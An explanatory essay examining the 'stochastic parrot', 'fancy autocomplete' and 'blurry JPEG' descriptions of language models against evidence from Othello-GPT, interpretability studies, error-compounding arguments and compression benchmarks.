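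So models reuse more phrases than good writers do, but they also write a great deal that nobody wrote before. This rules out the crude version of the parrot, in which a model only plays back its training text. It is weaker evidence against Bender's version, because the n-gram model of Jane Austen also stitched together sentences that Austen never wrote, and random words would be even more original. A current model differs from these because its new text makes sense over many pages. Counting sequences cannot explain how it does that, so an explanation requires looking inside the model.

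### Othello and the solar system

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a small test case for the claim that language models lack "any model of the world". In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a GPT-style network on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid and flip any row of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". It received no rules or board, and nothing in its data indicated that the 60 tokens stood for squares.

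After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To see whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on the square C5, which removes about a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate on those missing games was only 0.02%.

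They then looked for the board in the network's internal activity, using probes like the ones that found latitude and longitude in Llama-2. Each probe classified every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, hardly better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later explained the gap between the two probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, and a linear probe trained on that distinction works very well.

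A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. In the middle of a game, they altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board, such as one with a single disc turned over, and then let the network continue. If the network was using this record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered one. Judged against the altered board, it wrongly included or left out an average of 2.68 moves without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to those positions, so the network could not have been looking up what usually comes next.

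Bender and colleagues argued that text from a language model could not be grounded in a model of the world, because of what the training data lacked. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that inference, at least for a very small world. It was trained only to predict sequences of symbols, and it developed a working record of the board they described. But a list of moves completely determines the state of an Othello board, and 20 million games cover Othello thoroughly, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. Salvaggio would also object to the word "world", since he accepts that a language model may model its own closed system and denies only that this represents the state of our world.

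Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) supply the best evidence on the other side. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation generates all these paths:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a small amount of new data to predict the forces. This should have been easy if the network had already been using Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best matched those predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and it was different for each sample of solar systems.

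They ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello, fine-tuning them to reconstruct the board. The boards often came out wrong, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones. So a network may use only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move, even where a probe can find the rest.

These results show that accurate prediction doesn't prove that a network has grasped the underlying law, but they don't support the claim that it has no model at all. Johannes Kepler surely had a model of the solar system, and he could predict the planets' positions decades before Newton explained the force behind them. The networks in both studies were also small and trained on a single kind of data. A large language model has been trained on physics textbooks as well as on numbers, so we would need to test that model to learn whether it applies Newton's law to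 a new problem.

### A description or a hypothesis?

In May 2026, Bender rejected this way of testing the phrase. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, published on Medium, she wrote that the phrase is a description of language models and was never an empirical hypothesis. She had made a similar point in the interview with Costello and colleagues, saying that denying a language model an inner life is no insult because it is "just a description".

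The stochastic parrot description could be false, because whether a language model stitches text together haphazardly and whether it has any model of the world are questions of fact about particular machines. If the phrase "without any reference to meaning" simply follows from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, no experiment on Othello can refute it, but it also can't be used to predict what a model will get wrong. In 2021, Bender and colleagues treated the absence of understanding as a question of fact too, writing that one can show it by removing misleading cues from the test data. If BERT's failure on a corrected test counted as evidence, a later model's success on one should also count.

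Mitchell defends the phrase more narrowly. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critical essay on LessWrong, her 2026 post *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* distinguishes language models from AI systems, the larger products that contain them, and holds that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. She also values the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. The essay shares this worry but objects that it was not what the phrase originally meant, since the 2021 paper makes that point separately. The objection seems too strict, because the sentence that defines the phrase opens with a warning about how the output may seem and comes at the end of a section on why people misread it.

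Mitchell's distinction matters because hardly anyone now uses a bare language model. People use products that search the Web, run code and check the results, and on Mitchell's account the phrase "stochastic parrot" does not apply to these products. Bender does apply it to them. In the interview she called the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", although they combine a language model with a search engine. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist.

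The co-authors differ just as much in what they fear. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview with Duran (2026), Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that billionaires talk about them to stay in control of the technology. Mitchell also worries about who controls it, but she gives more weight to what the systems may do. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the risks to people, including to their lives, grow as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

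## "Fancy autocomplete": what follows from predicting the next word

People who call a language model fancy autocomplete start from the fact that it produces text by repeatedly choosing a next token, and that a phone keyboard also suggests next words. They differ a good deal in what they infer from this.

### Who used the phrase, and what they meant

In June 2022, a Google engineer said the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in the essay *Nonsense on Stilts* that LaMDA was only a very good autocomplete. He meant that it picked words to fit the context and had no connection to the world those words describe.

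A year later Castor and Gerard, two writers known for criticizing cryptocurrency, called ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete". They concluded that it makes up its correct answers the same way it makes up its false ones, and that more data would not make it think like a person. They also used the comparison to dismiss fears of human extinction, writing that "mashing the autocomplete button isn't going to destroy humanity".

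By 2024 the phrase was a cliché, with variants such as "autocomplete on steroids". In *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Ball (2024) wrote that critics kept repeating "glorified autocomplete" and argued that reinforcement learning was proving them wrong. Still, in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models do not think but make statistical guesses about which word comes next. The journalist Kelsey Piper answered him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026).

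So people have used "autocomplete" to mean that language models lack contact with the world, are unreliable, don't think, or are harmless. None of these follows just from predicting words, and the phone keyboard helps show why.

### How phone autocomplete works

A keyboard app uses its language model to interpret typing as well as to suggest words. When someone types by sliding a finger across the keys, two different words can leave almost the same trail, so the app uses the model to estimate which is more likely after the words before it. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes n-gram models for this task that store at most 1.5 million word sequences.

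*Security and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020) explains that Google's keyboard, Gboard, also used to run on an n-gram model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the example of such a model suggesting "chips" after "fish and". But "that's not how autocomplete works anymore", he says in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024).

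Google replaced the n-gram model with a small neural network. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) extracted the network from the app and found that it turns each typed word into a list of 96 numbers, updates its internal state, and gives a probability to each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Apple's new autocorrect would use a transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. The programmer Jack Cook then examined Apple's software and, according to Willison's *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model*, found what looked like a miniature GPT-2 with 34 million parameters and a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens. *Apple’s New Transformer-Powered Predictive Text Model* notes that it has six main layers, compared with 12 to 48 in versions of GPT-2.

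| | iPhone keyboard, 2023 | Chatbot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at each step | A probability for each possible next token | The same |
| Parameters | About 34 million | Up to trillions |
| Who picks the next word | Usually the person typing | The program, thousands of times in a row |
| Later training | Adapts to its owner's typing | Instructions, human preferences, problems with checkable answers |
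| Other programs it can use | None | Search engines, calculators, code |

The comparison is more accurate than many of the people who make it probably realise, because a recent phone runs a small language model. But this makes it a weaker argument. When autocomplete used a table of counted phrases, one could point to the table to explain why it would never write an essay. Apple's keyboard uses the same basic method as GPT-3, which has about 5,000 times as many parameters, so the method can't be what makes the keyboard's suggestions so limited.

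### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has argued that producing text one token at a time in itself limits language models. Systems that work this way are called autoregressive, because each output becomes part of the next input. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he presented the argument on Twitter and at NYU's 2023 public debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces the tweets.

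Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the tree of correct answers, and n the number of tokens in the answer. Then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

When e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages of English, about 0.004% of the time. Better training doesn't help much. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1% and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. LeCun concluded that developers could make e smaller but never get rid of the problem without giving up autoregressive models.

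The algebra is correct, but the formula applies only if e is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a text that has gone wrong stays wrong. LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). According to PPC Land, his slides still included the formula in September 2025, with a note about the assumption and a comment that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

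The formula's result depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose that a model never errs on nine questions out of ten, and on the tenth each token has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but at 100 tokens the model gets about 90% of its answers right, where the formula gives 37%, because the errors all fall in the same tenth of the answers. Real models also make far more errors on some questions than on others.

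The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one commenter points out that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and replace it with the right one. The probability of error then goes up and comes down again, which the formula does not allow. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. If r is the chance of recovery at each token, then over a long text:

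P(on track) → r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this settles at about 91% and stays there however long the text gets. Any steady chance of recovery keeps it from falling to zero. The values of e and r are only illustrative, and Miranda proposes a test of the two formulas but reports no results.

One could defend LeCun by reading his definition strictly, so that a token leaves the tree of correct answers only when no continuation could end well. Errors are then permanent by definition, but e must be tiny, because a writer can follow almost any mistake with a correction. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 77.9% on competition mathematics at the end of its training, with answers that could run to thousands of tokens. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, that accuracy corresponds to about one such error per 20,000 tokens. At that rate, the formula no longer rules out long answers.

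Some texts, such as proofs, need every step to be right. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about 0.003% of the time. If a proof checker tests each step and the model may try each one five times, the figure rises to 99.9%, assuming that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. In practice a model that is stuck often repeats the same mistake, and a valid step can lead to a dead end, so the true gain is smaller, but it is still large enough to make an otherwise hopeless method useful.

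The best defence of LeCun in the LessWrong discussion relies on a gap in the training data rather than on the formula. Models are pretrained on text by people, which seldom contains the kind of mistakes models make. When ChatGPT analysed a chess game, for example, it might write that a player had lost the queen when the queen was still on the board. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model was now continuing a text unlike any it had learned from, and its next moves got worse. The commenter who made this argument later tried GPT-4, which played legal and decent chess until well into the game and then suggested three illegal moves.

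The commenter also put the point mathematically, arguing that as a model's text grows in length n, its probability by the standards of human writing falls as exp(−nτ) relative to typical human text, where τ measures how far the model's habits differ from people's. The post's author replied that the model only needs to make sense, not copy human writers exactly. This reply is right, since the text of a novelist whose habits differ slightly from the average writer's would show the same exponential decline.

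The chess example describes a real weakness of systems that learn only by imitation. The commenter thought that fixing it would require a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the Internet, and that nobody would ever make one. Reinforcement learning later supplied something similar without anyone writing the corrections, because it rewards attempts in which the model recovers from its own mistakes.

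LeCun also objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas people think longer about harder problems. In 2024 he expected that systems that could do the same would be built very differently from autoregressive models. Reasoning models are still autoregressive, and they spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens before they answer. LeCun can fairly call this inefficient, but it did not require the redesign he expected.

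In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun put more weight on another argument. He said that predicting tokens works for language because a vocabulary is finite, but that nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. This argument does not show that long texts must go wrong, though it may be a good reason to build robots differently.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

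LeCun also said that people plan an answer before putting it into words and that language models do not. People naturally think this of anything called autocomplete, since a program that picks only the next word seems to have no use for later ones. Rhyming verse is a good test of planning, because the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A poet who ignored the rhyme until the last word would often get stuck.

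In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined how a model does this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choose a word that fitted.

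To see what happened inside the model, the researchers trained a second network to break its activity down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or sound. They then traced which features influenced which others. By the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" feature then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

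Activity of this kind might have been a by-product with no effect on the line, so the researchers intervened on it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The words before the last one changed too, which is good evidence that the model was using the chosen word to build the line.

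The experiment has limits. The second network only approximates the model, and the researchers wrote that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even in 2024. Planning one line of verse is also much less than planning a book, and the finding does not establish how far ahead any model plans in ordinary prose.

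But it does show that a model can produce one word at a time without considering only one word at a time. It also suggests why prediction might lead to planning. Most couplets in the training text rhyme, and the words in the middle of a line depend on how the poet meant it to end, so a model that works out the likely ending early will predict the middle better too.

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, had already made a general argument of this kind. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he spoke with the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in a conversation transcribed as *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who did it, and the model has to predict the next word,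 which is the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that the model would have to follow the plot to do this well, so better prediction means more understanding.

Hinton makes the same argument in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023). He agrees that the models just predict the next word, but says that "you have to be really intelligent" to do so very accurately. As a test, he told GPT-4 that the rooms of his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4 answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, and that painting the yellow ones would waste resources.

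The novel is a good counterexample to the claim that predicting words must be a shallow task. Some next words are easy, but others require working out who was in the library at midnight. Training gives little reward for solving the case, though. If a model treats six suspects as equally likely, its penalty for the culprit's name is −ln(1/6), or 1.79. If it solves the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11. This reduction of 1.68 applies to a single token, so in a novel of 100,000 tokens it lowers the average penalty by less than 0.00002. A model could therefore predict the book very well on average without being able to identify the culprit.

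Training favours a skill more strongly when it helps with prediction throughout a text. Sutskever described an early OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had labelled the reviews. An unhappy customer's mood affects the wording of the whole review, so tracking it improves the network's predictions throughout. Tracking what people want and know helps in predicting a great deal of writing, which makes Sutskever's argument more plausible than the example of the murderer's name alone would.

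The model could also guess the name in other ways. The murderer in such novels is often the person the reader least suspects, and for a famous book the model may have seen a plot summary. In the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Hinton as saying that understanding is "the only way" to be really good at predicting the next word. A reader of the post asks how Hinton knows this. The question is fair, because the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated planets predicted their paths almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law.

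Gelman's own objection is based on observing how he works. In research meetings, he often responds to a problem with whatever it reminds him of. These answers come easily and are often useful, but at some point he has to stop and think hard, which feels different. He concludes that good responses don't have to come from understanding. Another reader replies that Gelman's quick associations draw on years of careful reasoning. That seems right for him, and something similar may be true of models. Either way, how an activity feels to a person is weak evidence about how a machine does it.

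Hinton also argues that large models understand language because understanding simply is turning words into features and using the interactions between those features to predict the next word. He traces the idea to a network he built in 1985, with about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. By that standard, however, the 1985 network understood language, and so does Apple's keyboard, so few people who ask whether ChatGPT understands them would be satisfied with the definition.

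The detective novel shows that next-token prediction can reward understanding, so "it only predicts words" doesn't prove that a model lacks it. Finding out whether a particular model solved the case or guessed requires a test, preferably with a new novel. Sutskever was more cautious in the same conversation than his example suggests. When Huang asked whether GPT-4 could reason, Sutskever suggested that the term was hard to define and that the ability might still be on the horizon, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

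### What the label leaves out

Sutskever and Hinton defend prediction, whereas Piper argues that the products people use are no longer simply predictors, much as Grzankowski and colleagues do. She writes that "fancy autocomplete" describes pretraining and ignores the later stages of training. She ran GPT-2, a base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire, whereas a current chatbot would answer the question.

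Piper adds that a chatbot asked for text that is grammatical but as surprising as possible will produce some. If it could only give the most likely continuation of ordinary text, it should fail at this.

One of her readers objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training shifts the probabilities but almost all the information comes from pretraining. The model does still give a probability to each possible next token, but reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities represent. After pretraining, 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how often "all" would come next in text like this, which one could check by counting. After reinforcement learning, a high probability for a token mostly reflects that such tokens led to rewarded answers. It is no longer an estimate of what anyone else would write, so "prediction" is a misleading word for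 it.

The reader has a stronger case about where the abilities come from. Piper credits the later stages with almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see, but her comparison can't establish this, because GPT-2 is both far smaller and less trained than any current model. GPT-3 could do sums and give advice about bears as a base model, once someone found the right prompt. Sutskever said in 2023 that the later stage communicates what developers want the model to be and does not teach it new knowledge. Developers use far more reinforcement learning now, and researchers still dispute how much it adds.

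Her main point holds whatever the answer is. Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT will respond to a question learns little from the fact that it predicts likely text, and would do better to ask what its developers rewarded it for.

### Traces of prediction

The autocomplete comparison explains one kind of evidence better than its critics do. If pretraining shapes a model to produce likely text, the model should make more mistakes when the correct answer is unlikely text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*.

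One of their tasks was to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that moves each letter back decodes an ordinary sentence and an odd string of words equally well. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode hidden messages that varied in how probable they were, as measured by GPT-2. GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable.

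They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no harder. Models were better at decoding text whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a popular way to hide spoilers on the Internet, than text with shifts that people seldom use. Models were also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with no such use.

These results fit the comparison well. On the improbable messages, GPT-4 apparently started to decode and then drifted towards more normal wording, much as a phone changes an unusual surname into a common word. People do something similar when they read a misprinted word as the one they expected. But autocomplete alone can't account for the 13%, because guessing what usually comes next wouldn't produce an improbable sentence. GPT-4 must have been decoding to some extent.

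A year later the same researchers repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It also used more tokens on the improbable messages, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right.

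This counts against the stronger form of Piper's argument, because pretraining still affected which answers o1 got wrong even after developers had trained it at length to reason. It counts equally against the idea that next-token prediction sets a fixed limit, because o1's score on the least probable messages was close to GPT-4's on the most probable ones. Since o1 dates from 2024, new measurements are needed to know the size of the effect in current models. On this task, a model that can run code can also easily avoid the problem by writing a few lines that move the letters back.

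## Ted Chiang's blurry JPEG: language models as lossy compression

The parrot and autocomplete comparisons are mostly about how a language model writes. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is more interested in what a model keeps of the text it learned from. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) argues that it keeps a rough copy. The New Yorker published the essay on 9 February, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Chiang also gives a good argument against his own comparison and says what would make it obsolete.

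### The photocopier and the floor plan

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. Before printing, the machine compressed the scanned image by storing similar-looking patches only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch.

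Compression is lossless if a program can restore the original exactly, and lossy if it can restore only an approximation. Text files and software need lossless compression because one wrong character can be disastrous, while photographs and music can usually lose some detail without harm. JPEG is lossy, and so was the copier's format. The copier printed sharp, legible numbers that were wrong, and nobody could tell without the original plan. If the printout had been blurry, people would have known not to rely on it.

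Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose access to the Internet forever and wants to save all the text on the Web, but whose server has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that much, so this person writes a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead. The exact words are lost, but the server can still answer questions with the gist of the text. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this server.

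The comparison explains hallucinations as compression artifacts, like the false 14.13. If a program has to restore text after discarding 99% of it, much of the result will be made up. The comparison also explains why ChatGPT can seem to understand what it writes. A lossless version would answer every question with a quotation from a web page, and people would see it as a slightly better search engine. ChatGPT rewords the material, as a student who understood the lesson would, so readers credit it with understanding too.

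This last point is a good warning. Rewording is weak evidence of understanding, though it is not evidence that understanding is absent. Testing for understanding requires questions whose answers are not on the Web in any wording, and Chiang discusses some of these later in the essay.

Chiang is less convincing on parody. Image programs fill in a missing pixel by averaging the ones around it, which is a form of interpolation, and he says ChatGPT does the same when someone asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. But averaging two texts, unlike averaging two pixels, doesn't produce another text. ChatGPT wrote of the need for one "to separate his garments from their mates", which puts the socks in the place of a people leaving an empire. Calling this interpolation doesn't explain how the model produced that parallel.

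### Do hallucinations come from lack of space?

Some evidence on hallucination fits Chiang's comparison well. Kalai and colleagues traced hallucination partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and a program that stores regularities would lose those facts.

The hundred-to-one ratio comes from the thought experiment and does not describe GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its training text came to 570 gigabytes, and an ordinary zip program shrinks English text to about a third of its size without loss. GPT-3 was therefore larger than a zipped copy of its training text. Parameters are not simply storage space, and how much text a model stores has to be measured, but a shortage of disk space can't be what made GPT-3 hallucinate.

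A language model can also learn not to answer when it lacks information, whereas a JPEG program has to fill every gap. Lindsey and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, asked the model which sport an invented person, Michael Batkin, plays. When they had it continue text, as a base model does, it answered pickleball. When they asked it as a chatbot, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him.

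The researchers found features inside the model that make it answer "I don't know" and are active by default in conversations. When a name is familiar, other features suppress these and let the model answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known name, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without intervention if a model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

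Chiang wondered whether developers could eliminate fabrication while keeping rewording, the harmless kind of blur, and he expected an answer soon. Fine-tuning has since reduced fabrication but not eliminated it. In cases like Batkin's, the model wrongly estimates whether it has the relevant information, whereas Chiang's photocopier makes no such estimate.

### Why better prediction is better compression

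The link between language models and compression is more than an image. If a program can predict a text, it can store the text in less space, because it only has to record where the predictions went wrong. Claude Shannon worked out the limit in 1948. With the best possible code, a token to which the model gave probability p takes up

−log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10. After "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "your" 0.15, so "all" takes 1.18 bits to store and "your" takes 2.74. These are the training penalties of 0.82 and 1.90 in a different unit.

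A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to this limit. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" might get the part from 0 to 0.44. If the text continues with "all", the program keeps that part and divides it again. The next token, "the", has a probability of 0.77 and gets the part from 0 to 0.339. After the last token, the program stores a number inside the final interval that takes as few binary digits as possible. Likely texts end in wide intervals, which need few digits.

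To restore the text, another copy of the program runs the same model and gets the same probabilities. It finds the token whose interval contains the stored number, outputs that token, and repeats. The restored text matches the original exactly, although the model would probably have written something else without the stored number.

Pretraining therefore rewards a model for compressing text well. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested how well such models compress data. They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

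| Method | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for any file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, for any file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the model's own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

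The paper's abstract gives slightly better results for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, a model trained on text compressed pictures and sound better than programs designed to compress them. The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it looks, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia.

The photographs are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model is a blurry copy of the Web. Chinchilla almost certainly had no copy of them, even a blurry one. It received them in pieces of 2,048 bytes and had to infer the regularities of each piece from its opening bytes. The small network, which had been trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the files. Chinchilla must have learned something more general from its training text that it could apply to a kind of data it had not been trained on.

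This ability has limits. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the comparison on a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed nearly all of them more than the language model did. On one collection of bird sounds, FLAC made the files about six times smaller, while the language model made them about four times smaller.

Delétang and colleagues also measured something different from what Chiang described. Their compression is lossless, and both sender and receiver need the whole 140-gigabyte model. Chiang treated the model alone as a lossy compression of its training text. The mathematics shows that training rewards good compression, but it doesn't show how much of the Web the parameters retain.

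### The Hutter Prize and the calculator

Chiang knew that compression could also be a reason to take language models seriously. Since 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, a co-author of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, has offered money to anyone who can losslessly compress an extract from Wikipedia further than the previous winner. The current file is one gigabyte, and the record, set in September 2024, is 110.8 megabytes, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Hutter reasons that a program has to find regularities in a text to compress it, and that the best possible compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand what Wikipedia is about.

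Chiang explains this with a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. An ordinary compression program could shrink it somewhat, but the best way would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. The file then needs to store only the questions, and the calculator can also do sums that were never in the file. In the same way, a program that includes the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out much of the text on the physics pages and reconstruct it later.

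This is the strongest argument against reading "compression" as "mere copying", and James Somers, a programmer and writer, makes it in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (2025), published in the same magazine. He agrees that an early ChatGPT was a blurry JPEG of the Web, but he thinks compression is why the models have become more intelligent. He draws on a 2003 book by Eric Baum, which argued that understanding is compression. For example, a line fitted to hundreds of measurements of height and shoe size replaces them with one rule, which also predicts the shoe size of people who weren't measured. Somers adds that DeepSeek's model is about one six-hundredth the size of its training data, and suggests that such models may be starting to learn general rules, like the calculator in Chiang's example.

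The prize provides little support for this. Between July 2019 and September 2024, the best result on the one-gigabyte file improved by 5%, while language models went from GPT-2 to the first reasoning model. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, blames the rule that counts the program's size towards the total. The rule stops people from hiding the data in the program, but it also keeps large models from competing. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

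In principle, sender and receiver can avoid this rule by both starting with a small untrained network and training it on the text as it arrives, so that neither has to send the parameters. The essay cites a 56-million-parameter network of this kind that beat one of the best conventional programs on the prize's file when it was allowed to use a graphics processor. This result fits Hutter's theory better than the prize's own results do.

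However, we can't tell from a good score what kind of regularity a program has found. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the winning programs are learning syntax, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting, and points out that one could tune a program heavily to this one file. Compression is evidence of understanding only if it comes from rules that also work on new cases, as a calculator's do. Chiang therefore asked whether language models had learned arithmetic.

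### Adding 36 and 59

GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers. Chiang noted that most of its correct answers could not have come from memory, since few web pages contain "245 + 821". But its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1, although many web pages explain how. He concluded that GPT-3 had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and that its apparent grasp of subjects such as economics was probably no deeper.

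Chiang was right about GPT-3, but later models have passed this test. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved most of a set of competition problems without a calculator, though each problem takes many correct calculations. In 2026, models proved open conjectures, which is much harder than adding five-digit numbers. Reasoning models do better partly because they can write out their working, which turns a long addition into a series of one-digit additions that even GPT-3 could do.

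Passing a test does not show how a model passes it, so Anthropic's researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used neither of the two obvious methods, looking up the answer in a huge memorised table of sums or adding the way schools teach.

Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other added only the last digits, finding that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

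The last-digit step is a memorised table, but it covers only 100 pairs of last digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and it works for numbers of any length. This is the kind of compression Chiang described, where a rule replaces a list of examples.

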